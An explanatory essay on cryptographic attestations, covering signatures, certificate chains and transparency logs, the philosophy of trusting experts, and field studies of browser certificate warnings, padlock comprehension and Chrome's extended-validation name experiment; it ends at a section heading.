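# Cryptographic attestations that non-experts cannot check

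## What an attestation proves and who checks it

An attestation is a signed statement about a thing (a key, a file, a running program, a test result) that other people can check with software. A web browser checks one whenever it opens a secure page, and a phone checks one before it installs an update. Election officials and camera makers also use attestations, and engineers now propose them for claims about AI systems, such as which model produced an answer. The checks rest on cryptography that most of the people who depend on the results cannot follow, and many of them do not know that a check took place. The subject therefore includes the mathematics, what people take an attestation to prove, and whether they end up trusting the right things.

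### One signed file, from signer to reader

Suppose a surveyor inspects a house and emails the buyer a PDF with the finding that the roof is sound. The buyer wants to know whether the file came from the surveyor and whether anybody altered it on the way.

The surveyor's software first computes a hash of the file, which is a short number that a fixed, public procedure derives from all of the data. The common procedure SHA-256 turns any file, whether one line of text or a feature film, into 256 bits. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing "sound" to "unsound" in the file flips about half the bits in the hash. Some files must share a hash, because there are more possible files than hashes, but finding two that match by trial and error takes around 2^128 attempts, more than any computer can make. This protection lasts only until someone finds a shortcut, as researchers did in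 2004 for the older procedure MD5.

Next the software computes a digital signature from the hash and a secret key. A toy version of RSA, one of the oldest signature methods, is small enough to follow by hand. The surveyor publishes two numbers, n = 33 and e = 3, as her public key, and keeps a third, d = 7, to herself. Say the hash of her report is 4 (a real hash runs to nearly 80 digits). To sign, her software raises 4 to the 7th power, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, which is 16. That 16 is the signature, and it travels with the file. The buyer's software raises 16 to the 3rd power, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4. It then hashes the file that arrived. If that hash is also 4, the software accepts the signature; if someone edited the report on the way and the hash is now 5, it rejects it. In general, with h for the hash and s for the signature:

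$$s = h^d \bmod n, \qquad \text{accept if } s^e \bmod n = h$$

Anyone who can split n into its prime factors can work out the secret d. For 33 that takes a moment. For the 617-digit numbers in common use, nobody has published a way to do it on existing computers. (Real RSA signatures also pad the hash before the calculation, to block some attacks that the toy version would allow.)

All this ties the file to a key, but anyone can generate a pair of keys and put the surveyor's name on them. A certificate links the key to her. It is a small file that contains her name, her public key and an expiry date, and an organisation called a certificate authority has signed it. To check that signature, the buyer's software needs the authority's public key. Authorities usually keep a root key offline and use it to sign a certificate for a working key, which then signs customers' certificates. The buyer's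 PDF reader checks the report with the surveyor's key, her certificate with the working key, and the working key's certificate with the root key. It accepts the root key because a company put it on a list that came with the software, and the buyer has almost certainly never looked at that list.

If the authority makes a mistake, or a thief gets hold of its working key, a forger can obtain a certificate in the surveyor's name, and every step of the chain will still check out. A transparency log can help expose such a certificate. It is a public record to which an authority adds each certificate it issues, and from which nobody can secretly remove one. The log's software hashes the entries, hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one number represents the whole log. Changing any old entry changes that number, so observers who compare the numbers they have received will notice.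 Proving that one certificate is in a log of a million takes about 20 hashes. The log doesn't stop the forger from obtaining a certificate, but the real surveyor, or a service she pays to monitor the log, can discover it by checking the entries.

The later cases use two more tools. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor, designed so that even the machine's owner cannot read or alter what happens inside. It can sign a report of which program it is running, using a key that the chip's manufacturer vouches for. A zero-knowledge proof shows that someone did a computation correctly, without revealing the private inputs. A loan applicant could use one to show that the income on a signed tax record exceeds a threshold without revealing the figure to the lender.

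### Who does the checking

In the surveyor's case, the PDF reader did all the checking for the buyer. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, names the roles in this arrangement. Published by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical protocols, it describes how one machine can find out whether another is in a fit state to deal with. An attester produces evidence about itself, such as signed measurements of its software. A verifier compares the evidence with known-good values and with endorsements, such as a manufacturer's assurance that the device's signatures can be trusted. The verifier then issues a result, and a relying party acts on it. One example in the RFC is a bank's server that refuses to transact with a machine not known to be in a good state.

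Birkholz and colleagues describe two routes for the messages. In the passport model, the attester gets a result from the verifier and presents it to the relying party. In the background-check model, the relying party receives the raw evidence, which it cannot interpret, and forwards it to a verifier. The relying party does not examine the evidence itself in either model. In an early 2026 draft, among the IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts*, Birkholz and four co-authors call it unrealistic to expect every relying party to examine evidence.

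The relying party must therefore trust the verifier, which in practice means storing the verifier's public key, or the key of an authority above it, as a "trust anchor". A cautious relying party can first ask the verifier to attest to its own condition, but something then has to appraise that evidence too, and the chain of checks ends at a key that somebody chose to install.

These role names fit machines better than people. The relying parties in RFC 9334's use cases are machines such as routers, servers and a watchdog timer, and each applies a written policy that its owner, typically an administrator, has configured. A house buyer looking at a tick on a PDF has no written policy and relies on her own guess about what the tick means.

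### Three questions behind one tick

That guess can go wrong because a short message such as "signature valid" runs together questions that need quite different kinds of answer.

Checking whether the signature is correct means doing the arithmetic with 16 and 33. Every properly written program gets the same answer, and the check requires no judgment.

Knowing whose key made an attestation depends on people and procedures. The certificate authority checked an application against a document or a database, by hand or with a script, and decided that the key belonged to the surveyor. Someone at a software company decided to put that authority on the list of trusted authorities. The surveyor also had to keep her secret key from being stolen. In *Ten Risks of PKI*, Ellison and Schneier (2000) objected to the word "trusted" because in the cryptographic literature it means only that an authority handles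 its own private keys well. "Who made it trusted?" they asked. They also reported that every authority's practice statement they had read disclaimed all liability and any meaning to the certificate.

A valid signature does not show that the signed statement answers the reader's question. A house buyer wants to know whether the roof will leak, but the signature on the survey would be just as valid if the surveyor had never inspected the roof. Ellison and Schneier similarly point out that a certificate from a well-run authority might be good enough for a micropayment but unsuitable for a million-dollar purchase order. Checking the signature does not settle whether the certificate is good enough for a particular purchase.

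Attestations about machines have the same problem in a less obvious form. Unmitigated Risk's *Attestation, What It Really Proves and Why Everyone Is About to Care*, an essay by a security practitioner, divides them into those about where a key came from and how well a device protects it, and those about what code is running. A YubiKey, a small hardware token for logging in, can produce a signed certificate that a given key originated inside the token, but the certificate is no evidence about the laptop the token is plugged into. A reader who confuses the two kinds of attestation will take valid evidence of one thing as evidence of the other.

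Even when an attestation is about which code is running, somebody has to declare which program is the right one. In *Can Attestation Follow in the Footsteps of TLS?*, Will Scott describes an organisation that runs Nextcloud, a file-sharing program, on Amazon's servers. The hardware can report a hash of what is in memory, but the "correct" hash to compare it with might come from Nextcloud's developers, from the organisation that deployed the program, or from an integrator who repackaged it with plugins. Scott considers this question unsettled and probably the most useful one to settle next. A match would show only that the expected program is running, not that the program is any good. Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge this when they write of systems in a good state "(for some value of 'good')".

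### Depending on people who know more

So the reader has to rely on other people's judgement to answer two of the three questions. If she cannot do the arithmetic, she has to rely on it for the third as well, because she is trusting whoever wrote the PDF viewer. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether such reliance can be reasonable.

John Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argues that a belief can be rational even if the person holding it cannot check the reasons for it. If B has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe a proposition, then B has good reasons to believe it too, even if B cannot carry out A's inquiry, judge its merits or understand it. Otherwise, Hardwig argues, most beliefs in any complex culture would be irrational, and people would become less rational as their culture learned more. Scientists also rely on work they cannot check themselves.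 Hardwig cites a particle physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how a given number in it was obtained.

Hardwig requires the chain of appeals to end with someone who has the evidence. A layman who checks one expert by asking another is still relying on an expert. A chain of certificates looks much like Hardwig's chain, but the resemblance is a little misleading because each link transmits only the claim that a particular key belongs to a particular name. The person at the end of the chain works at the certificate authority and has evidence for that claim, but not for what the key's owner signs about a roof.

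What should a layman do when experts disagree? Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, felt that Hardwig had made a novice's trust blind, and listed five kinds of evidence that a novice can use:

- how the experts argue, for instance whether one of them keeps leaving rebuttals unanswered
- whether other experts agree
- what third parties think of each expert, including formal credentials
- the experts' interests and biases
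- their track records

In discussing interests, he cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs. In that study, 38% of the studies funded by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies.

Goldman's treatment of agreement matters most for attestations, because it shows when a second opinion is worth nothing. Let X stand for the first expert believing a hypothesis H, and Y for the second expert believing it. The weight of their joint testimony is

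$$\frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \neg H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \neg H)}$$

Suppose the first expert would believe H with probability 0.8 if it were true and 0.2 if it were false. The first fraction is then 0.8/0.2 = 4. If an equally good second expert reached her view independently, the second fraction is also 4 and the product is 16. If she copied the first expert, she would have agreed whether or not H was true, so the second fraction is 1 and the product stays at 4. More copyists would not change it. By this reasoning, five apps that accept a certificate because they all consult the same list of authorities count as one opinion.

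Goldman put most hope in track records. A novice cannot tell today whether an eclipse predicted for 2130 will happen, but anyone watching on the day can, and an astronomer who is repeatedly right earns trust from people who know no astronomy. This seems correct, but it is a problem for attestations because a buyer may never learn that software accepted a forged signature. A scheme that fails unnoticed and one that never fails can look the same to her for years.

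Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, doubts that Goldman's list can help a novice who does not already trust reliable sources. To judge whether a consensus is independent enough to count, a novice would need to know how much deference is normal in that field, which takes a good deal of the expertise she lacks. Levy thinks people use the criteria to extend trust from sources they already rely on to new ones, which works when the original sources are reliable. Goldman himself called his conclusion "decidedly mixed" and accepted that a novice will only occasionally know the experts' track records.

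In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, Onora O'Neill (2002) writes, "Where we have guarantees or proofs, we don't need to trust". She argues that trust is necessary because all guarantees are incomplete. A correct signature is about as close to a proof as daily life offers, but it does not show whose key made it or whether the statement is useful. In her view, more information does not fill such a gap by itself. People place trust well when they can trace a specific claim to a source and check that source in some way, and a lot of material they cannot assess may make them more suspicious.

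*What makes a Good Auditor?*, a 2009 lecture by O'Neill, separates trust from trustworthiness, as do Birkholz and colleagues. Trust is a choice that one party makes about another, and trustworthiness is a quality of the other party. Trust is valuable to the person who places it only if she places it well. O'Neill added that a system of accountability should both make people behave better and give outsiders evidence they can use, and that it can do the first without doing the second. Her example is the medical consent form. The doctors are probably trustworthy, but the patient signs the form having understood very little. Attestations may likewise protect people who learn nothing from them.

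### Four measures of success

An attestation scheme can do one of those two jobs without doing the other, so asking whether it works is too vague. Studies of such schemes measure at least four different things, and people often mistake a good result on one for a good result on another.

Comprehension means understanding what an attestation or a warning says. Researchers test it by asking people to explain a message or to pick its meaning from a list. Adherence means doing the safe thing after a warning, even without understanding it. Someone who closes a page because the red colour alarmed her has adhered without comprehending. If an engineer knows that a warning comes from a misconfigured server and clicks through it, that counts as comprehension but not adherence.

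Reported trust is what people say when asked how much they trust something. It is easy to collect, and O'Neill devotes most of her lectures to arguing against relying on it. In a 2007 Ipsos MORI poll that she cites, 90% of British respondents said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth, and 18% said so of journalists. But people who say they distrust hospital consultants still want their operations, and complain when the operations are late. Behaviour is better evidence, provided people had a choice. Drinking the only water available shows neither trust nor distrust. Similarly, if software blocks an unsafe page outright, every user stays safe, but a researcher learns nothing about what they believed.

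Calibrated trust is high when the thing deserves it and low when it does not. Measuring it takes both good and bad cases, and the researcher has to know which are which. Suppose, with invented figures, that people who see one badge on signed documents rely on 95% of the genuine documents and 95% of the forged ones, while people who see a second badge rely on 80% of the genuine documents and 10% of the forged ones. A survey would probably find more reported trust in the first badge, even though only the second helps people tell genuine documents from forged ones. Adherence can mislead in the opposite direction. A person who obeys every warning has a perfect adherence score, but if most of the warnings are false alarms, she is rejecting many things that deserved her trust.

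## Browser warnings about website certificates

When a browser cannot confirm a site's certificate, it stops loading the page and shows a full-window warning, and the user must decide whether to continue. Researchers have measured this decision on an unusually large scale because browser makers can record how people respond to millions of real warnings.

### What the browser checks

The checks apply to encrypted pages, whose addresses begin with https. The browser follows the chain of signatures from the site's certificate to a root key, as the house buyer's PDF reader did. It compares the dates on each certificate with the device's clock and may also look up whether an authority has withdrawn any of them. It then compares the name in the site's certificate with the address the user asked for. Akhawe, Amann and colleagues (2013), in *Here's My Cert, So Trust Me, Maybe?*, stress the importance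 of this last comparison. An attacker can always get a genuine certificate for attacker.com and present it to someone who is trying to reach bank.com, and the browser can detect this only by comparing the names.

Certificate checks guard against anyone on the network between the user and the site, such as a criminal on public Wi-Fi, an internet provider or a government. Without the checks, any of them could pose as the site and read or alter all the traffic. The warning is therefore about the connection to the website and doesn't indicate whether the site itself is honest.

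Certificate checks often fail when nobody is attacking. A site's owner may forget to renew a certificate before it expires. If a laptop's clock slips back a year, a certificate issued last month appears to start in the future. A hotel's Wi-Fi network may intercept the first page a guest requests to show its own login page. If the requested page is encrypted, the network's certificate will not match. Microsoft (2022) describes one such case on a developer blog, with a certificate issued to "US" by "US", and acknowledges that the user really is undergoing an interception attack, though probably not a malicious one. Some employers also intercept encrypted traffic to filter it. Google's *Get help with common error messages in Chrome* explains that a work computer will show certificate errors if it lacks the certificate for its employer's filter.

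Acer, Stark and colleagues (2017), in *Where the Wild Warnings Are*, traced the causes of errors in 361 million reports that volunteers using Google's Chrome browser sent over the course of a year. More than half of the errors came from the user's device or network rather than the website. Governments ran 65% of the most-visited sites that did cause warnings. Some of these sites use a government's own root key, which citizens are supposed to install but often don't. Acer and colleagues worried that this trains people to click through warnings on sites such as tax portals.

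From 15 March 2027, Chrome will show a full-page warning for any site whose certificate depends on an authority's key of a common type called P-256, according to Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026). The change is part of a move towards cryptography that can withstand quantum computers. If a site owner misses the deadline, visitors will see the warning even if nobody is intercepting their connection.

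### The arithmetic of false alarms

Take a million connections, and suppose that an attacker intercepts one of them and that 1 in 100 of the rest triggers a warning for some harmless reason. The browser will show one real warning and about 10,000 false alarms, so about 1 warning in 10,000 is real. In general, let a be the share of connections under attack and f the share of harmless connections that trigger a warning. If every attack triggers one too, then

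$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{warning}) = \frac{a}{a + f(1-a)}$$

When attacks are much rarer than false alarms, the chance that a warning is real is close to the ratio of attacks to false alarms, so halving the false alarms roughly doubles that chance. Better detection of attacks would not raise this estimate, which already treats every attack as caught by the browser.

Akhawe and colleagues measured how often website certificates would trigger browser warnings. From February to November 2012, they logged encrypted connections leaving ten university, research and government networks with about 300,000 users, and ran the certificates through Firefox's checking code. Of 3.9 billion connections, 1.54% would have produced a warning. They calculate that if one connection in a million were an attack, users would see 15,400 false warnings for every real one.

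The attack rate in that calculation is an assumption, and the 1.54% is rough. A page can open many connections to fetch images and scripts, so a failed connection does not always produce a full-page warning. The networks were also mostly academic. But the estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of thousands for real attacks to make up a large share of the warnings.

*Improving SSL Warnings* (Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, 2015; SSL is an older name for the web's encryption protocol) reports that most Chrome users saw at most one certificate warning a month. If 1 warning in 15,401 is real, someone who sees one warning a month will see a real one about every 1,300 years.

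That average hides large differences between people. Felt and colleagues mention Syrian internet users who saw certificate warnings when the country's telecom ministry allegedly attacked connections to Facebook, and Chinese users who saw them during attacks on Google and GitHub. If 1 connection in 100 were under attack and the false alarm rate stayed at 1.54%, about 40% of warnings would be real. Users under attack would still see the same warning page as someone whose hotel network triggered a false alarm by asking for a room number.

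### Is it rational to ignore them?

If nearly every warning is false, clicking through may be sensible. *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (Herley, 2009) makes this argument about security advice in general. Everyone who follows a piece of advice spends time and effort on it, but it benefits only the few who would otherwise have become victims. The total benefit therefore cannot exceed the harm those victims would have suffered. If an attack hits 1% of users a year and each victim loses 10 hours, the average loss is 0.98 seconds per user per day, and any advice that takes longer than that a day wastes more time than the attack does.

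As far as Herley could determine, all the certificate errors that users saw were false alarms. If so, heeding them brought no benefit. He adds that banks generally reimbursed victims of online banking fraud anyway.

The later measurements allow a rough version of this calculation for certificate warnings. If a real attack takes up 10 hours of a user's time, as in Herley's example, and 1 warning in 15,401 is real, then a user should spend no more than about 2.3 seconds on each warning. Felt and colleagues note that Chrome users decided within 2.1 seconds for half of the warnings they saw. The match is presumably a coincidence, but it makes the users' quick decisions look more reasonable.

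There are several replies to Herley. Some warnings signal real attacks, as in the Syrian and Chinese cases, and the harm can be worse than a day lost to fraud that a bank will reimburse. A dissident whose email the government reads may go to prison, and an average over all users is little help in deciding what that person should do. Attacks may also be rare partly because the warnings exist. If everybody clicked through them, attackers would gain more by intercepting connections. Acer and colleagues therefore insist that browsers must keep the warnings despite the false alarms.

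This suggests that browser makers and website owners should fix the problem, though it doesn't make the individual user's calculation wrong. Akhawe and colleagues describe attention as a shared resource. A site that lets its certificate lapse uses up attention that a bank's customers may need later, and it faces no penalty for doing so.

### From the laboratory to real browsing

Early experiments suggested that most people ignored the warnings. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) summarises two studies that Sunshine and colleagues ran in 2009. The first surveyed 409 people online about the warnings in Firefox 2, Firefox 3 and Internet Explorer 7, and fewer than half said they would continue to the site. In the second, 100 people saw the warnings in a laboratory while looking up information. On their bank's website, 90% clicked through in Firefox 2, 90% in Internet Explorer 7, and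 55% in Firefox 3, which had a more complicated warning. On a university library's site, the figures were 95%, 100% and 60% respectively.

Fewer than half of the survey respondents could accurately explain a warning in their own words. One said, "I use a Mac so nothing bad would happen". Using a Mac does not prevent someone from intercepting the connection, though it might help against viruses.

Laboratory experiments probably exaggerated how often people click through certificate warnings. When Sotirakopoulos and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment, more than 40% of participants said the laboratory setting had influenced them to click through, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task. In a 2007 study by Schechter and colleagues, 53% of all participants clicked through a warning on a bank's site, but only 36% of those who used their own passwords did.

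In May and June 2013, Akhawe and Felt recorded how Chrome and Firefox users responded to 25.4 million warnings outside the laboratory, using data from people who had agreed to share statistics. Users clicked through 70.2% of Chrome's certificate warnings and 33.0% of Firefox's. The Chrome rate is based on 16.7 million certificate warnings, while the Firefox rate is based on only 10,976, all shown to people testing pre-release versions.

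The rest of the 25.4 million were warnings about malware and phishing sites, which users clicked through only 7% to 23% of the time. Akhawe and Felt present their results as evidence against the belief that users are oblivious to security, and quote Herley as an example of that belief. This seems a little unfair to Herley, who describes users as weighing drawbacks against benefits. Malware and phishing warnings are almost always correct, so if people heed those and ignore certificate warnings, they are behaving much as Herley would predict.

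Some users also seem to have considered what the warnings said. Chrome's warning named the problem, and people clicked through 81.8% of warnings about an untrusted issuer but 57.4% of those about an expired certificate. Technical skill did not make people more likely to heed the warnings. Users of the nightly test version of Firefox, who are probably more expert than most, clicked through 43.0% of certificate warnings, compared with 32.2% for users of the more stable beta version. The nightly users may have been better at spotting false alarms, or just more confident.

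Differences in how the browsers work may account for part of the 37-point gap between their click-through rates. Firefox could remember a user's decision to accept a certificate, while Chrome asked again on every visit. Akhawe and Felt imagine a user who turns back from one faulty site and visits another nine times. The same behavior produces two warnings and one click-through in Firefox, a rate of 50%, but ten warnings and nine click-throughs in Chrome, a rate of 90%. Chrome also blocked some important sites outright when a check failed, so its figures left out the cases where users were probably most careful. Akhawe and Felt estimate that this blocking could explain up to 15 points of the gap.

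In *Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning*, Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues (2014) tested the effect of appearance by putting a copy of Firefox's warning into Chrome. They randomly assigned users to one of seven versions and recorded 130,754 warnings over ten days. Users clicked through 67.9% of Chrome's own warnings and 56.1% of the copies. After allowing for Firefox's additional pop-up, the researchers estimated that design accounted for between a third and a half of the gap between the two browsers' click-through rates.

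It was less clear which part of the design mattered. Earlier psychological research had found that people cooperate more near images of watching eyes, so one version of the warning showed a policeman staring at the user. Its click-through rate was 68.9%, slightly higher than with no picture. A staring criminal lowered the rate to 66.5%. Requiring a second click made almost no difference, because 98% of people who made the first click also made the second.

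### Plain words and a blue button

For a 2015 study, Felt and colleagues rewrote Chrome's certificate warning so that people would understand it, or at least turn back. The old warning was titled "The site's security certificate is not trusted!" and had a paragraph about security credentials and operating systems. The new one was titled "Your connection is not private" and had a single sentence warning that attackers might be trying to steal information such as passwords, messages or credit cards. A standard readability formula put the old text at an eleventh-grade level and the new text between sixth and seventh grade.

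They tested comprehension with 7,537 responses to one-question surveys, comparing the new text with the old one and with the warnings in three other browsers. One question asked what might happen if the user ignored the error while checking email. It offered two answers, that the computer might get malware or that a hacker might read the email, and the second was correct. With the new text, 49.2% of respondents chose it, compared with 37.7% for Chrome's old text and 36% to 39% for the other browsers. Random guessing would give 50%, so respondents did about as well as chance with the new text and worse with the other warnings.

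Another question was what information a hacker might see if the user ignored a warning on a bank's website. Only 18% of those who saw the new text picked bank statements, while 65% picked "All of the above", which included documents on their own computer. Respondents did better on the third test, rating an attack as more likely on a banking site than on a film site whichever text they saw. That rating is correct because banks seldom misconfigure their certificates.

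Felt and colleagues then ran a field experiment on pre-release versions of Chrome in June and July 2014. As well as rewriting the warning, they had redesigned the page so that the button for going back to safety was bright blue, while the link to proceed was plain grey and appeared only after a click on "Advanced". They call this use of visual cues to promote a recommended choice "opinionated design". To separate the effect of the words from that of the design, they showed one group the new text in the old layout.

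| Text | Design | Adherence | Warnings shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 30.9% | 4,551 |
| New | Old | 32.1% | 4,075 |
| New | New, grey background | 58.3% | 4,633 |
| New | New, yellow background | 53.3% | 4,528 |

The new wording raised adherence by 1.2 percentage points, and the new design raised it by another 26. Google released the grey version to all users in August 2014, and adherence rose from 37% in the old warning's last month to 62%. It was still 61% several months later, so novelty is unlikely to explain the rise.

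Design succeeded where explanation failed partly because a person who decides in about two seconds may not read even one sentence, but can see which button stands out. The designers also faced a conflict between pieces of good advice, because a warning that is short and free of jargon has little room to explain where the attacker is and what is at risk. Even a user who understood every word would often be unable to tell whether this particular warning was false. The blue button let her act on the browser maker's view that turning back is usually wise, without judging the warning herself or knowing the reasons for that view, much as Hardwig's layman relies on an expert.

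The hidden link probably contributed as well, though the experiment did not test it separately from the colours and the layout. The extra click in the 2014 study did not matter, but the first button there read "I Understand the Risks", which is more obviously a way forward than "Advanced". Some people may have turned back only because they could not find how to continue to the site. Felt and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and say that they wanted to convince users, not trick them. They watched Chrome's help pages for complaints about a missing link and found none.

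A more serious limitation of the redesign is that the data did not distinguish real attacks from false alarms, so the higher adherence rate is no evidence that people became better at telling them apart. Chrome recorded 20.2 million warnings in the first weeks after the release, so a rise of 25 percentage points means that users turned back about 5 million more times than they otherwise would have. If 1 warning in 15,401 was real, about 330 of those decisions stopped an attack, and the rest kept people away from safe pages.

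### Fewer false alarms, and a new warning

Only reducing false alarms changes that ratio. Acer and colleagues added several features to Chrome that diagnose common harmless causes of certificate warnings, and expected them to replace about a quarter of those warnings. A user with a wrong clock now sees "Your clock is behind" or "Your clock is ahead", and one on hotel Wi-Fi sees "Connect to network". Unlike the general warning, these messages identify a problem the user can fix.

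For years, Chrome stopped pages with expired certificates from loading but opened unencrypted pages (http, with no s) normally, with only a small "Not Secure" label in the address bar. Unencrypted pages are the worse risk because they have no certificate to check and anyone on the network can alter them. DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026), in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections*, explain that when unencrypted pages were common, a stronger warning would have made the browser unpleasant to use. They also say that people overlook the label and that it appears only after the unprotected connection has happened. If an unencrypted page immediately forwards the user to an encrypted one, the label never appears, though an attacker could have hijacked the first step.

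Thompson, Acer and colleagues (2025) report in *HTTPS by default* that the encrypted share of page loads in Chrome rose from 30–45% in 2015 to 95–99% around 2020, then levelled off. In October 2025 they announced that Chrome 154, due a year later, would ask users for permission before opening any public site without encryption.

A warning on even 2% of page loads would have recreated the false alarm problem, so Chrome limits the warning in two ways. It does not repeat the warning for an unencrypted site that the user visits regularly. It also skips private addresses, such as the settings page of a home router. These addresses cannot easily get a certificate, and only somebody on the same local network could attack them. In a trial with a small share of users, the median user saw less than one warning a week, and 95% of users saw fewer than three.

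Google shipped the change on schedule, starting with users who had chosen Chrome's enhanced protection mode. The Japanese software news site 窓の杜 reported in *「Google Chrome 154」が公開、HTTP接続時に警告する「Ask before HTTP」が既定有効に* (2026) that Chrome 154, with the warning on by default, began reaching desktop users on 22 September 2026. On 21 October DeBlasio and colleagues confirmed that the default covered all users.

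These warnings differ slightly from certificate warnings. Their statement that a site does not support a secure connection is always true, but an attacker is hardly ever present, so almost all of them are false alarms by the usual definition. Their rarity may keep people from learning to dismiss them. *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt* (Pogorelec, 2026) quotes early Google figures showing that nearly 95% of desktop users see no such warning in a given week and fewer than 1% see three or more. The rates are even lower on phones.

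## The padlock and the verified company name

Starting with early versions of Netscape in the 1990s, browsers showed a padlock when a certificate passed every check, at first in various parts of the window and later in the address bar. The padlock is a positive indicator, a sign that appears when a check succeeds. Many people thought it meant something other than what the browser had checked.

### A private connection to anybody

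A padlock meant that the connection was private and led to the domain in the address bar, but it was not evidence of who ran the site. *The Impact of Secure Transport Protocols on Phishing Efficacy* (Ma, Reynolds and colleagues, 2019) describes how researchers at the University of Illinois put a copy of the university's login page at illinois-abuse.com in March 2018. (Phishing means luring people to a fake site to steal their passwords.) The researchers controlled that domain, so they could get a valid certificate for it, and visitors to the encrypted version had a private connection to the fake page.

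The researchers emailed 266 of the university's IT staff, half with an encrypted link to the page and half with an unencrypted one. Among those who opened the email, 72% of the people sent the encrypted link followed it, compared with 60% of those sent the unencrypted one. The group was small enough that this gap could easily be chance (p = 0.17), though it is consistent with people taking encryption as a sign of honesty.

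Surveys give firmer evidence of the confusion. Von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark, in *It builds trust with the customers* (2022), asked 1,880 American Chrome users to tick everything the padlock meant. Of these, 74% ticked "the website is secure", 70% ticked "the connection to the website is secure", and 51% ticked that it was safe to enter data. Only 11% gave the correct answer, which was to tick the connection and nothing else.

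That 11% comes from a strict test. For *Rethinking Connection Security Indicators* (2016), Felt, Reeder and colleagues asked 733 people to describe the green lock in their own words, and 40% mentioned the connection while only about 3% wrote that it vouched for the site. Those respondents were mostly young men who read technology news, so they probably knew more than most. But a list of plausible options can also lead people to tick ideas they would not have thought of themselves. Felt and colleagues counted "safe to enter data" as correct if the person seemed to be thinking of eavesdroppers, whereas ticking a similar option in the later survey counted as over-confidence. The share of users with a dangerous misunderstanding is therefore less certain than the 11% suggests, though Fiona Carroll, in *Do you know what the padlock icon on your web browser means?*, reports an even lower 5% for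 UK adults.

The padlock was once a fair rule of thumb for whether a site was safe. According to Felt and colleagues, a valid certificate used to be too much trouble for a typical phishing site, so padlocks tended to appear on honest sites. That changed when certificates became free and automated. Von Zezschwitz and colleagues cite an estimate that 82.7% of phishing attacks used certificates in early 2021. The FBI had already advised the public in 2019 not to trust a site just because it had a lock icon, according to iTnews Asia's *Chrome to drop lock icon showing HTTPS status*.

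### A company's name in the address bar

Certificate authorities also offered Extended Validation (EV) certificates, which came closer to what people wanted to know. To get an ordinary, domain-validated certificate, an applicant only has to prove control of the domain, which usually takes minutes. For an EV certificate, the authority also checks that a legally registered company controls the domain, confirms the company's address and telephone number, and checks that the person applying is authorized to do so. This takes days or weeks and costs more.

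For about ten years, the main desktop browsers displayed the company's name and usually its country beside the address of any site with an extended validation (EV) certificate. *Why Are You Removing Website Identity, Google and Mozilla?* (PKI Consortium, 2019), a protest by companies that sell certificates, gives Bank of America's EV certificate as an example. It names a Delaware corporation with registry number 2927442 and an office in Chicago. The ordinary certificate for whoami.com contains no identity information except the name whoami.com.

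Under the industry's guidelines, these certificates were meant mainly to show users which legal entity they were dealing with, and secondarily to combat phishing. The guidelines do not treat a certificate as a sign that the company is law-abiding, trustworthy or safe. *The Web's Identity Crisis* (Thompson, Shelton et al., 2019) describes two researchers who exploited this. One registered a company named "Identity Verified" and got a certificate for it, so a browser would show those words in its own trusted part of the window. The other, Ian Carroll, registered "Stripe, Inc" in a different American state from the well-known payments company Stripe. Registration cost him $100, according to the security firm Sophos.

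The authority had made no mistake in either case, since both companies existed and the certificates named them correctly. But a user who saw "Stripe, Inc" would think of the other Stripe. An honest site could also puzzle a careful customer, as when the budgeting site mint.com appeared as "Intuit Inc.", the name of its owner.

Criminals can also deceive certificate authorities outright. In *Extended Validation in the Dark Web*, Maimon, Wu and colleagues investigated sellers on criminal marketplaces in 2018 and 2019 and concluded that organised crime groups had obtained EV certificates for shops and financial firms that did not exist.

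### Hiding the name from 1% of users

This checking could protect users only if they behaved differently when the company name was missing. To test whether they did, Google hid the name from a random 1% of users of Chrome's stable channel, the version most people have, for two weeks in January 2019. These users saw only a padlock on sites with EV certificates, while a control group of another 1% saw the name as usual. Each group contained millions of users.

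To someone in the first group, a real bank's site looked exactly as a perfect forgery would look if the forger had only an ordinary certificate. If people relied on the name, some of them should have left the page or held back their card details. Thompson and colleagues compared what the two groups did:

| Behaviour | Name shown | Name hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to EV pages, as a share of all page visits | 6.18% | 6.18% |
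| EV page visits that ended with closing the tab | 31.64% | 31.58% |
| EV page visits that ended with the back or forward button | 3.61% | 3.61% |
| Forms submitted, per EV page visit | 43.45% | 43.49% |
| Chrome's offers to fill in a saved card that users accepted | 55.52% | 55.91% |
| Downloads started, per EV page visit | 3.77% | 3.44% |
| Page Info opened, per EV page visit | 0.25% | 0.02% |

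Only the last difference is statistically significant. The estimates also rule out large effects. At 95% confidence, hiding the name lowered form submissions by at most 0.3 percentage points and the use of saved cards by at most 1.2 percentage points.

Page Info is the panel that opens when someone clicks the padlock or the company name. People opened it much more often when the name was showing, but hardly used its features more. They looked at the certificate's details on 0.0022% of page visits with the name showing and 0.0017% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Thompson and colleagues could not tell whether the extra clicks came from curiosity or from people hitting a large target by accident.

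Thompson and colleagues also compared the two groups on three measures at each of the 20 most-visited EV sites. At one unnamed site, people who could not see the company name made an average of 14.3 page visits, compared with 18.6 for those who could. This difference remained statistically significant after correction for 60 comparisons, while falls at four other sites did not. Thompson and colleagues call the effect at the one site small because individual users vary so much, though a 23% drop might matter to the site's owner. The page-visit averages are not adjusted for how much each group browsed in total, so they are weaker evidence than the figures in the table.

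The experiment could have missed some reactions, such as typing a throwaway password. It also did not cover sites with an obviously wrong address, where a missing company name might make someone look more closely.

### Fourteen designs

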